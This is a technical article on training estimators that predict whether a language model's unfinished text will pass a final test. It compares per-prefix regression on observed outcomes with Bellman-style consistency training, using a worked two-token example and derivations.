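# Training estimators of a partial text's chance of acceptance: Bellman consistency versus per-prefix regression

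## What a prefix value is and why it can be learned in two ways

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one and appends it to the text. This repeats until the sampler draws an end-of-text marker. Often there is a test that applies only to the finished text, such as whether the answer to a math problem matches the answer key, a program compiles, or a translation reads as formal. A prefix value estimator is a separate model, usually a neural network, that takes unfinished text and predicts the probability that the finished version will pass.

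An early prediction can save computation. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, used such estimators to tell promising from unpromising solutions to grade-school math problems after only a few tokens, when most of each solution was still unwritten. A prediction can also influence what the model writes next. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes an estimator for models that write out their reasoning before they act. The estimator scores each candidate next token by the chance that the whole chain of reasoning will end up correct.

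The *base model* is the fixed language model that writes the rest of the text. Its sampling settings count as part of it: the same network sampled at a higher temperature, meaning with flatter probabilities, is for this purpose a different writer. A *prefix*, written $s$, is a prompt together with the first tokens of a response, possibly none of them. A *completion* is whatever the base model adds to a prefix before the end marker. *Acceptance* is the event that the finished response passes the test, and a finished response carries the label 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The *prefix value* is then

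$$V(s) = P(\text{acceptance} \mid \text{the base model continues from } s).$$

The same quantity is called a value function in reinforcement learning. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), it is, up to a constant factor, an "optimal twist". *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "oracle potential" and allows any numerical score of the finished text in place of a 0-or-1 label.

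### The value depends on the writer

$V$ can sometimes be treated as a grade for the prefix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, sampled many completions from points before and after a false claim, "The only solution is x=0", in a model's solution to a trigonometry problem. The share of completions that reached the right answer fell by 0.992, from nearly 1 before the claim to nearly 0 after it.

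A prefix's value depends on the model that completes it, since a better model might notice a mistake and recover. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers one correct and one incorrect step on the same problem. A weak model struggles to solve the problem from either step, while a strong model solves it from both, so neither model's success rate is much help in telling which step was correct. The values separate the two steps only for a model of middling ability, or one with different strengths, that succeeds from the correct step and fails from the incorrect one.

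The gap between value and correctness also appears in measurements. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained networks to score individual steps of mathematical solutions. One network learned from 860,000 examples labelled by whether completions sampled from that step reached the right answer, and another learned from 264,000 examples that people had labelled for correctness. The network with human labels was much better at locating the first wrong step, with an average F1 score (which balances catching errors against passing sound solutions) of 56.5 against 40.1. The network trained on sampled completions was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished solutions, at 65.9 percent against 64.9, but a plain majority vote over the eight answers beat both at 66.2.

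*SCAN* (2025) treats labels from completions as noisy for grading steps, because they measure the completing model's chances and that model makes mistakes. A prefix value, however, is meant to measure those chances. The term "process reward model" can mean either kind of scorer, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes the two in a footnote.

### Reweighting the next token

Rejection sampling produces text that is sure to pass the test and is otherwise just what the base model would have written. It draws whole responses from the base model and discards the ones that fail. Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE* that this is wasteful. If one response in 10,000 passes, each accepted response takes 10,000 draws on average.

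The alternative is to build the condition into every choice of token. Write $p(y \mid s)$ for the base model's probability of the next token $y$, and $sy$ for the prefix extended by that token. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid s, \text{acceptance}) = \frac{p(y \mid s)\,P(\text{acceptance} \mid sy)}{P(\text{acceptance} \mid s)} = p(y \mid s)\,\frac{V(sy)}{V(s)},$$

provided $V(s)$ is above zero. A token that leaves the chance of acceptance where it was keeps its base probability. A token that doubles the chance becomes twice as likely, and one that makes acceptance impossible drops out.

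Multiply these factors along a whole response and the intermediate values cancel, because each $V$ appears once on top and once underneath. What remains is the response's base probability times its label, divided by the value of the prompt. That is the distribution rejection sampling produces, now without the discarded drafts. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, reach the same formula from another direction, by looking for the distribution closest to the base model among all those that never fail the test. (Closeness here is Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the base model. The paper prints the two arguments the other way round, which would make the divergence infinite whenever the base model can fail.)

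People want $V$ mainly because the base model already supplies everything else in the formula. $V$ accounts for how the text might continue, which a check on the text so far cannot do. One of Yang and Klein's tasks was to finish a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early. Their system first wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear" but left room for "clear" as the tenth syllable.

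Software that forces output to follow a grammar usually just removes the tokens after which no valid text is possible and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This masking accounts for whether a valid ending exists, but not for how likely the base model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) identifies this as the root of the distortion in such systems. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a two-letter example in which the mask leaves a first token's probability at 0.4, although its probability given a valid finished text is about 0.06, because the base model hardly ever writes the valid endings that exist after that token.

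### One number, two descriptions

Every completion of an unfinished prefix starts with exactly one next token. Splitting the completions by that token, and weighting each group by how often the base model starts that way, gives the one-step identity

$$V(s) = \sum_y p(y \mid s)\,V(sy).$$

The value of a finished text is its label. The sum includes the end marker as one of the possible tokens. In reinforcement learning, this equation is a simple Bellman equation, because the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted. Dividing both sides by $V(s)$ shows that it is also exactly the condition for the reweighted probabilities above to add up to one.

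The identity gives a procedure for computing values, which starts from the finished texts, whose values are known, and works backwards one token at a time to the prompt. This is infeasible at any realistic size, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token responses. *LatticeBridge* (2026) sets out the backward recursion for a test that a small finite automaton can track, but still cannot run it exactly, because the recursion also depends on the language model's internal state, which is continuous.

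The other description skips the intermediate prefixes. Let the base model finish the text from $s$ many times, label each result, and take the average:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\text{label of the finished response} \mid s].$$

A label is 1 or 0, so its mean is the probability of a 1. To see that the two descriptions agree, we can repeatedly replace each $V$ on the right of the identity with the sum for the next step until every text is finished. This gives a sum over complete responses of each label times the probability of its response given $s$, which is the average just described.

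### A tree with four responses

In this example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response has two tokens. The base model's first token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. After A, the second token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After B, it is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The test accepts a response if it ends in B.

| Response | Probability under the base model | Label | Probability given acceptance |
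|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28 |
| BA | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 |

The value of each of the four finished responses is its label. Working backwards from these labels gives $V(A) = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and $V(B) = 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. One step further back, the value of the bare prompt is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$.

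We can also compute these values by averaging labels. A tenth of the completions that follow A end in B, so the mean label after A is 0.1. The mean label after B is 0.6. With only one token left to write, the two methods compute the same sum. From the prompt, the mean label over all four responses is $0.63 \times 0 + 0.07 \times 1 + 0.12 \times 0 + 0.18 \times 1 = 0.25$, as before, but this calculation does not use $V(A)$ or $V(B)$.

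Using these values, the probability that the first token is A, given eventual acceptance, is $0.7 \times 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.28$, and the probability that it is B is $0.3 \times 0.6 / 0.25 = 0.72$. The second token is then certain to be B, since $0.1 \times 1 / 0.1$ and $0.6 \times 1 / 0.6$ both equal 1. The guided sampler therefore produces AB 28 percent of the time and BB 72 percent, as in the last column of the table. A grammar-style mask would leave the first token's probabilities unchanged, because either token can still lead to a B, and then force the second token to be B. Every response would be accepted, but 70 percent would be AB and 30 percent BB, nearly the reverse of the correct proportions.

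We can also use the tree to calculate how much a single token changes the chance of acceptance. Wang and colleagues rewrite the Bayes step in terms of odds. A token multiplies the odds of acceptance by its probability among accepted responses divided by its probability among rejected ones. At the prompt, the odds are 0.25 to 0.75, or one to three. An opening B has probability 0.72 among accepted responses and 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16 among rejected ones, a ratio of 4.5. The odds therefore rise to 1.5 to one, so $V(B) = 0.6$.

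Finally, a prefix's value depends on the model that completes it. Suppose the test and the first token stay the same, but a different model produces the second token, which is B with probability 0.8 after A and 0.6 after B. Then $V(A)$ is 0.8, and A is the better opening.

### Two ways to train

In practice, the values have to be estimated by a network trained on sample texts, and each description gives a way to train it. *Per-prefix regression*, or Monte Carlo training, is based on the average over completions. It takes a text with a known label and trains the prediction at every prefix toward that label. *Consistency training*, also called Bellman or temporal-difference training, is based on the one-step identity. It trains the prediction at a prefix toward the network's own predictions for longer prefixes, and uses real labels at the finished texts. Yang and Klein used the first method.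 Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained estimators both ways and compared them. Meng and colleagues combined both ideas in one loss function, with the label as the target and a penalty for breaking the identity.

Per-prefix regression uses the response BB's label of 1 as the target for the prompt, B and BB, although their values are 0.25, 0.6 and 1. This is correct because other responses pass through the prompt and fail, and over enough responses the labels at each prefix average out to its value. But any single target only approximates the true value, which is unknown. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning distinguishes the targets by how they approximate it. An observed outcome is one sample used in place of an expected value. A target built from the next step's predictions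 uses current estimates in place of the true values, and if it looks at only one sampled next step, it also uses a single sample in place of an expected value.

With unlimited data and a network that can represent $V$ exactly, both methods can reach the same answer, but with finite data they generally do not. Suppose the tree produces ten responses. Eight start with A, and one of those passes; two start with B, and one of those passes. The average label at the prompt is 0.2, while the identity, using the base model's known probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, gives $0.7 \times 1/8 + 0.3 \times 1/2$, or about 0.24. An imperfect network also makes the methods disagree, because the same weights have to serve every prefix and the two methods compromise differently where those weights cannot fit them all.

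## Regressing every prefix on the observed outcome

In per-prefix regression, the base model generates one or more complete responses to each prompt, and the test labels each response. That label is the target for every prefix of the response.

A 1,000-token response supplies about 1,000 training examples, one per prefix, but a single forward pass over the finished text produces predictions for all of them. This works because in a decoder-only transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, uses this property to score partial and finished responses with a single model.

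Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response, $L$ for the label and $\hat V$ for the network's prediction. The loss for one response is either the squared error

$$\sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - L\big)^2$$

or the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_t \big[L \log \hat V(s_t) + (1-L)\log(1-\hat V(s_t))\big].$$

Cross-entropy is the usual choice for a classifier. Squared error also works when the outcome is an arbitrary score instead of a label.

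The recipe comes from Yang and Klein, whose FUDGE stands for "Future Discriminators for Generation". Earlier systems that reweighted a frozen model's tokens asked whether the text already had the desired property, whereas FUDGE's classifier predicts whether the finished text will have it. For their poetry and topic tasks, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, the model they wanted to steer. (For formality they used text that people had written, so that classifier learned about other writers' endings.)

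The poetry task also shows how to get usable labels for a test that the base model almost never passes. A couplet's second line had to scan, rhyme and end a sentence, and the 10 million samples contained essentially no correct couplets. A single label for the whole test would have been 0 for nearly every sample. Yang and Klein instead trained a separate predictor for each requirement and multiplied the three probabilities, assuming the requirements are roughly independent. Given the first lines of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the guided model succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned GPT2-Medium and 0 percent for the unmodified model.

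Mudgal and colleagues restated the method as CD-FUDGE, using squared error and a numerical reward. This version makes it easy to see what the regression converges to.

### Why copied labels lead to the right value

Take one prefix $s$ and consider all the responses the base model might write from it. A fraction $V(s)$ of them pass. If the network predicts $c$ at this prefix, its expected squared error is

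$$V(1-c)^2 + (1-V)c^2 = (c-V)^2 + V(1-V).$$

The last term does not contain $c$, so the error is smallest when $c = V$. For cross-entropy, the expected loss is $-V\log c - (1-V)\log(1-c)$. Its derivative is $-V/c + (1-V)/(1-c)$, which is zero only at $c = V$. Both losses have their minimum at the conditional expectation of the label, which is the prefix value.

In the tree, one in ten responses passes after A. The correct prediction, 0.1, has an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a prediction of 0 and 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. No prediction can have an expected error below 0.09, because the outcome after A is uncertain. A training loss well above zero therefore does not necessarily mean the estimator is bad.

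The expected loss over all the data is a sum of such terms, one for each prefix, weighted by how often the base model writes that prefix. If the network can set each prediction freely, it minimises the sum by minimising every term, so it recovers $V$ at every prefix the base model can produce. Nikulkov proves the squared-error result for any final score with finite variance. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, the gradient from observed outcomes equals the gradient the network would get if its targets were the true values. They also prove convergence to the best parameters, but under conditions on the shape of the loss that a deep network need not satisfy.

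The proof requires that the base model wrote the responses, since a network trained on another writer's text learns the chance of acceptance when that writer continues the prefix. It also restricts how the loss weights each prefix. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Value Model* that the weight may depend on the prefix itself but not on what came after it. Averaging the loss within each response before averaging over responses is common, but it breaks this rule because it weights every token by one over the response's final length.

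Suppose half the completions of a prefix pass, and the passing ones make responses of 100 tokens while the failing ones make responses of 300. With weights of 1/100 and 1/300, the best prediction is

$$\frac{0.5/100}{0.5/100 + 0.5/300} = 0.75,$$

although the value is 0.5. Adding up the errors over all tokens in a batch, and dividing by the total number of tokens, avoids the problem.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each prefix by its best continuation instead of by the conditional expectation. In its example with numerical rewards, one prefix leads half the time to the best possible response, which scores 6, and otherwise to one that scores −6. A second prefix always leads to a response that scores 4. Regression gives the first prefix a value of 0 and the second a value of 4, so it ranks the second higher even though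 that prefix cannot lead to the best response. Scoring by the best continuation makes sense when searching for a single excellent response. With 0-or-1 labels, however, that score is 1 for every prefix that can still pass, which is no more information than a grammar mask provides. Sampling accepted responses in the right proportions requires the conditional expectation.

### What "independent" means here

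Regression treats prefixes independently, in that no term of the loss contains predictions at two different prefixes. The loss therefore does not directly penalise a network that predicts 0.4 after both A and B but 0.25 for the bare prompt of the tree, where the one-step identity would require 0.4. Exact values satisfy the identity, but imperfect estimates can violate it.

The predictions all come from one set of network weights, so an update for one prefix changes the predictions for others, including prefixes of other prompts. The method needs this sharing because most long prefixes occur only once in any training set. For such a prefix, a lookup table would just store its one observed label, 0 or 1, and it would have no prediction for a new prefix.

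The targets are also not statistically independent, because all the prefixes of a response share one label. If the response failed through bad luck, the targets for all its prefixes are too low.

### A thousand targets, one label

A label at a prefix with value $V$ has variance $V(1-V)$. The variance is largest at $V = 0.5$, where it is 0.25 and every label differs from the value by 0.5. It shrinks to zero as $V$ approaches 0 or 1.

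When success is rare, the outcome label has a small variance but a large relative error. At $V = 0.01$, its standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the value itself. Estimating $V$ with a standard error of 0.001, a tenth of its value, takes 9,900 independent labels. Relative errors matter because guided decoding depends on ratios of values.

Long responses help less than their number of targets suggests. Let $s'$ be a later prefix of the same response as $s$. The errors in their two targets are $L - V(s)$ and $L - V(s')$. Given $s'$, the second error averages to zero, which leaves

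$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L-V(s))(L-V(s')) \mid s'\big] = V(s')\big(1-V(s')\big).$$

So the covariance between the two errors is the average variance still left at the later prefix. For example, a 1,000-token solution might have a value of 0.5 for its first 900 tokens, until a final calculation determines whether it passes. All 900 targets are then 0.5 too high if the solution passes and 0.5 too low if it fails. Averaging over those positions removes none of the error, because the 900 different inputs share one random outcome.

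This is noise, not bias, so it averages out over enough responses. It can still matter at realistic sample sizes. Mudgal and colleagues found that their regression-trained estimator predicted response lengths much more noisily than their consistency-trained one.

### Several completions from the same prefix

The direct way to reduce the variance is to have the base model finish the same prefix $K$ times and use the share of completions that pass as the target. The target stays unbiased, and if the completions are independent, its variance falls to $V(1-V)/K$. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) defines its training signal this way for partial solutions to reasoning problems. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) uses the same method after appending each plausible next token to a prefix, sampling $K$ continuations for each token.

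Neither loss needs any change to use a fractional target. A target of 12/16 has the same effect on training as 16 copies of the prefix, 12 with label 1 and four with label 0, each at a sixteenth of the weight. But the target has to be the share of continuations that succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to label a reasoning step from its continuations. The "soft" label is the share that reach the right answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does. The expected hard label is $1-(1-V)^K$, so with eight continuations a prefix of value 0.1 gets an average target of 0.57, and more continuations raise it further.

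The drawback of repeated completions is the number of tokens they require. A 1,000-token response has 1,000 unfinished prefixes, counting the bare prompt. Sampling 16 continuations from each would take about 8 million tokens if every continuation ended at the original length. The same number of tokens would be enough for 8,000 new responses of that length, each with its own independent label.

For that reason people usually sample from only a few points in each text. *ExTra* (2026) used repeated completions to check whether a model's uncertainty about its next tokens identifies promising partial solutions. The study sampled 32 solutions to each of 22 competition math problems and cut every solution at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of its steps. After filtering, 600 prefixes remained, with 16 continuations each, or 9,600 in all. With 16 continuations, the estimate for a prefix of value 0.5 has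 a standard error of 0.125. Estimates this noisy can still separate strong prefixes from weak ones, but they would often misorder two prefixes whose values differ by 0.05.

*ProAct* (2026), which trains language models to act in interactive environments, calls repeated rollouts of the language model "prohibitively expensive" for valuing even a single state. It instead finishes the episodes with a policy that picks actions at random. This is fast and allows many rollouts, so the variance is low. But the average estimates the state's value under random play, and adding rollouts does not remove the difference between that and its value under the language model.

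### Is one outcome the wrong target?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, object to regressing every prefix on the observed outcome. They argue that a prefix's value is an expectation over many possible continuations, whereas regression trains every prefix on the reward of the one continuation that happened. They say this ignores that prefixes contribute differently to the outcome, adds substantial noise and assigns credit badly.

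They are right about the noise, but the proof above already covers the mismatch between one outcome and an expectation, because a single outcome is an unbiased sample of the expectation and the loss is smallest there. Prefixes of the same response share a target but can still get different predictions, because each prefix begins a different set of responses.

The objection is stronger when data are scarce. If each long prefix occurs once, a network that memorises its training set will give all the prefixes of a response the same number. This is overfitting to noise, and more responses or less training would reduce it. The loss that Hu and colleagues criticise is also biased, but not in the way they describe. As they write it, the loss averages over the tokens of each response, which introduces the length-dependent weights that shift the minimum.

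Their replacement avoids the cost of repeated completions by asking for less. It averages the predictions over a response and compares only that average with the reward:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat V(s_t) - R\Big)^2,$$

where $T$ is the response's length and $R$ its reward. This aggregate loss does not determine the value of each prefix. In the tree, set the prediction after A to any number $a$, then predict $-a$ for AA and $2-a$ for AB. Both responses now have the right average, and the loss is zero. The same trick works after B with any other number. One perfect solution predicts 0.6 after A and 0.1 after B, the true values exchanged. The true values themselves have an expected loss of about 0.034, so training would move a network away from them.

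These solutions use predictions below 0 and above 1, which the linear output layer in Hu and colleagues' estimator permits. Restricting predictions to between 0 and 1 corrects them in the two-token tree, but predictions for longer responses are still wrong. Suppose the value is 0.5 after the first token, moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance after the second, and the third token determines the outcome. The best-fitting predictions after the second token are then 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

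Hu and colleagues still got better results with the aggregate loss. They trained estimators with each loss and used them to steer two small base models at every token, on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions. A separate reward model scored the responses.

| Base model and prompts | Unguided | Per-prefix loss | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
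| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

The aggregate loss did better in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 3.9 points. Per-prefix regression also improved on the unguided model every time. It beat a baseline that applied a reward model for finished text directly to partial text. That baseline lowered Qwen's score on general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57.

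These results are evidence about steering, but only weak evidence about which loss estimates values better. The training responses came from existing datasets written by other models, so neither estimator was learning the base model's values. The aggregate loss also produced predictions that varied much more within a response. If both estimators ran at the paper's default steering strength, the one trained with the aggregate loss probably influenced the choice of token more, so the comparison mixes the strength of steering with the accuracy of the estimates.

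Hu and colleagues checked whether the extra variation was meaningful. They inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into responses and measured how many standard deviations the predictions on those tokens fell below the predictions on the rest. With the Qwen estimator on general chat data, the drop halfway through a response was 4.80 for the aggregate loss and 1.28 for per-prefix regression. At the start of a response, the drop was larger for regression, at 5.23 compared with 2.09 for the aggregate loss.

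The aggregate estimator is clearly better at locating a flaw in the middle of a text, but that is different from predicting the outcome. If a burst of nonsense ruins a response, the prefix value should fall and stay low, because every later prefix still contains the nonsense. The test instead favours predictions that recover as soon as the nonsense ends. A score for each token's own contribution would recover this way, and the aggregate estimator plausibly learns such a score because its loss fits only an average over tokens.

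### Full outcomes at scale

Zhang and colleagues applied regression on full outcomes to the number of tokens a model has yet to write, which needs no test. Raw lengths range from a few tokens to more than 32,000, so they compressed the target to $-(1-\gamma^{\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens remaining and $\gamma$ is a constant just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.997$, which they used for the Qwen2.5 models, the target is about −0.26 for 100 remaining tokens and about −0.95 for 1,000.

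Their training sets for code, mathematics and general instructions held about two million examples in total, and they sampled up to 16 completions per prompt. Because these completions branch at the prompt, they reduce the noise there without the computation needed to restart from every later prefix. The loss on held-out data fell with larger networks, more prompts and more completions per prompt.

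They also tested the estimator against an approximation of the true expectation. For each held-out prompt, they sampled 64 completions, averaged the compressed lengths and converted the average back into tokens. Estimating from the prompt alone, a network with 1.5 billion parameters was off by 17.0 percent on mathematics and 33.0 percent on general instructions. With 32 billion parameters, the errors were 9.8 and 17.1 percent. Each training target was the length of a single completion, so the networks had learned to predict an average from individual outcomes, consistent with the proof.

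Zhang and colleagues prefer full outcomes because they require no extra computation, are unbiased for a fixed model and sampling method, and are available at every token. They call this supervision "dense", and every token does have a target, but all the targets in a completion are determined by its one random length.

They also tried bootstrapped targets. The parameter λ sets the target between the network's own next prediction (λ = 0) and the observed outcome (λ = 1). They report that λ = 1 worked best and explain that bootstrapping adds little because a finished text already gives the exact return at every position. They give no figures for the comparison. The same explanation would apply to any labelled set of finished responses, including one with pass-or-fail labels, but their evidence concerns only length.

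## Training a prefix to agree with its next-token extensions

Consistency training replaces the unknown values in the one-step identity with the network's own predictions. Mudgal and colleagues named their version CD-Q and modelled it on deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a network learns from its own predictions for later steps.

### The CD-Q loss

CD-Q takes a finished, labelled response and works through its prefixes. At each unfinished prefix $s_t$:

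1. The estimator predicts the value $\hat V(s_t)$.
2. The base model supplies its probability $p(y \mid s_t)$ for every possible next token $y$.
3. The estimator predicts $\hat V(s_t y)$ for the prefix that each of those tokens would create.
4. The probability-weighted average of these predictions becomes the target $v_t$.
5. A gradient step moves $\hat V(s_t)$ toward $v_t$, treating $v_t$ as a constant.

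At the finished text $s_T$, the target is the true label $L$. In symbols,

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12 \sum_t \big(\hat V(s_t) - \mathrm{sg}[v_t]\big)^2, \qquad v_t = \begin{cases} \sum_y p(y \mid s_t)\,\hat V(s_t y) & t < T \\ L & t = T. \end{cases}$$

The notation $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient. It tells the training software to ignore the fact that the target depends on the network's weights.

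The two-token tree from earlier shows how the labels travel backwards. Suppose a lookup table starts with 0.5 for every prefix, and each round replaces every entry with the target computed from the previous round's entries.

| Round | Finished texts | After A | After B | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | correct labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | correct labels | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
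| 3 | correct labels | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

All the values are correct after three rounds. A 1,000-token response would need about 1,000 rounds, because each round carries the labels back one token. Updating the table from the end of the text to the beginning would take only one round, and a neural network can also be faster because prefixes share weights. But early in training, most of CD-Q's targets are averages of arbitrary initial predictions, whereas in per-prefix regression the label reaches every prefix in the first update.

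Step 3 requires a predicted value for every one-token extension of every prefix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response has 50 million extensions, so running a separate forward pass for each is impractical. Meng and colleagues instead have the estimator output a vector at each position, with one predicted value for each possible next token. The target is the sum of these values, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The base model must still run on every training text, unless its probabilities have been stored in advance.

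The end marker is also a possible next token, but it needs separate treatment because adding it to a prefix produces a finished text, whose exact value is the result of the test. Running the test on every possible early ending would be slow if the test is a large neural network. Zhao and colleagues face the same problem at the last token, where any token in the vocabulary could complete the text. They choose that token using a learned approximation of the final score, and run the real scorer only on the texts they complete.

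The full average can also make a target unreliable, because it includes predictions for all extensions, while the loss trains predictions only at prefixes that occur in the data. If every training response in the tree began with A, the prompt's target would still give a weight of 0.3 to $\hat V(B)$, which no label had corrected. That value would depend on how the network generalized from other prefixes.

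### What the labels determine

At unfinished prefixes, the identity only requires predictions to be consistent with each other. A constant prediction satisfies it, since if the network predicts 0.4 everywhere, the average over the extensions is also 0.4 and every Bellman residual is zero. More generally, working backwards from any values assigned to the finished texts gives predictions that satisfy the identity at every unfinished prefix. The labels on the finished texts determine the one solution that describes the actual test.

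CD-Q's loss contains only one label per response. If a 1,000-token response passes, a network that predicts 0.4 everywhere has an error of 0.6 at the finished text and no error anywhere else. Its total loss is 0.18, or 0.00018 per token. A low average loss is therefore poor evidence that the estimator is good, and checking its predictions against observed outcomes is a better test.

The labels need not be 0 or 1. Nikulkov trained on pairs of responses labeled only by which one was better. A standard pairwise loss on the finished responses kept their scores meaningful, and the consistency term connected the scores of unfinished text to those final scores.

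### Using one next token instead of all of them

The sampled target replaces the average over extensions with the prediction for the one that occurs in the data:

$$v_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}).$$

If the base model wrote the text, this target is an unbiased estimate of the full average. Computing it requires no base-model probabilities, and the forward pass that produces the predictions also produces the targets. Maystre and colleagues found that training with targets built this way took practically the same time as per-prefix regression.

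The price is noise from the choice of token. With exact values, the variance of the sampled target is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid s)\big(V(sy) - V(s)\big)^2,$$

which at the tree's prompt is $0.7 \times 0.15^2 + 0.3 \times 0.35^2 = 0.0525$. The full-expectation target has no such variance, while the outcome label has a variance of 0.1875. At most positions in real text, the next token barely changes the chance of acceptance, and there the sampled target is almost as quiet as the full one. The difference is large at positions where a single token decides a great deal.

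The full-expectation target also avoids the length bias that comes from averaging the loss within each response. It is the same number whatever follows the prefix, so weighting by the response's final length cannot shift it. The sampled target can shift at any prefix where the choice of next token is linked to the final length. Maystre and colleagues average within responses, so their method is open to this bias.

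In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used sampled targets to estimate how hard a question is for a model before it answers. They trained a two-layer network on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. They trained each prediction to match the next one, and the last to match the true reward. They then used the prediction at the question itself as the difficulty estimate.

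A question counted as easy if the model got it right in three separate attempts. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, the network ranked a random easy question above a random hard one 94 percent of the time for one 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 81 percent for the best competing method. The competing methods included asking the model directly and checking whether its sampled answers agreed, but not per-prefix regression on the same hidden states. The result therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about difficulty, but not whether bootstrapping extracts it better than regression does.

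### Why the target has to hold still

Dropping the stop-gradient lets training adjust both sides of each difference. With sampled targets, this gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data.

Write $X_t$ for the prediction at $s_t$. It appears in two terms of the loss, $(X_{t-1} - X_t)^2$ and $(X_t - X_{t+1})^2$. Once we know $s_t$, the earlier prediction $X_{t-1}$ is fixed, because a prefix has only one predecessor, while $X_{t+1}$ depends on which token comes next. Setting the derivative of the expected sum to zero gives

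$$-2(X_{t-1} - X_t) + 2\big(X_t - \mathbb{E}[X_{t+1} \mid s_t]\big) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad X_t = \frac{X_{t-1} + \mathbb{E}[X_{t+1} \mid s_t]}{2}.$$

Nikulkov gives this formula for joint minimisation. It is wrong because the correct prediction is the expectation alone, and the network's prediction one token earlier does not affect the current chance of acceptance.

In the tree, with the finished texts fixed at their labels, the joint minimum correctly predicts 0.25 for the prompt. But it predicts 0.175 instead of 0.1 after A, and 0.425 instead of 0.6 after B, so the first token moves the prediction only half as far as it should. The expected sum of squared differences is 0.161 at the joint minimum and 0.1875 at the true values, so the optimiser would move away from the true values if it started there. A sampler guided by the joint minimum's predictions would start with B 51 percent of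 the time instead of 72 percent.

The cause is a variance term. For a given prefix, the average squared difference over next tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(\hat V(s) - \hat V(sy))^2\big] = \Big(\hat V(s) - \sum_y p(y \mid s)\hat V(sy)\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_y\big[\hat V(sy)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman residual, which we want to be zero. The second is the spread of the predictions across next tokens. Training can lower the loss by shrinking this spread, even though the true values also vary across next tokens.

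Estimating the squared residual without the extra term requires two independent next tokens, $y$ and $y'$, sampled from the same prefix. The expected value of the product $(\hat V(s) - \hat V(sy))(\hat V(s) - \hat V(sy'))$ is then the squared residual. In reinforcement learning, the need for a second sample is known as the double-sampling problem, and it is hard to meet because an environment can rarely be returned to the same state. A language model can draw another token from the same prefix. The full-expectation target avoids the problem because it involves no sampling.

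A stop-gradient fixes this with less compute. With the target held constant, the gradient at $s$ is proportional to $\hat V(s) - \hat V(sy)$, which is linear in the sampled value. Its average over next tokens is the correct residual, so one sampled token is enough. Nikulkov proves that an idealized version of this procedure makes every prediction equal the expected final score. It fits the last unfinished prefix to the final score, freezes that prediction, fits the prefix before it, and continues back to the prompt. Training all positions together with a stop-gradient only approximates this, because the later predictions are still changing while the earlier ones are being fitted to them.

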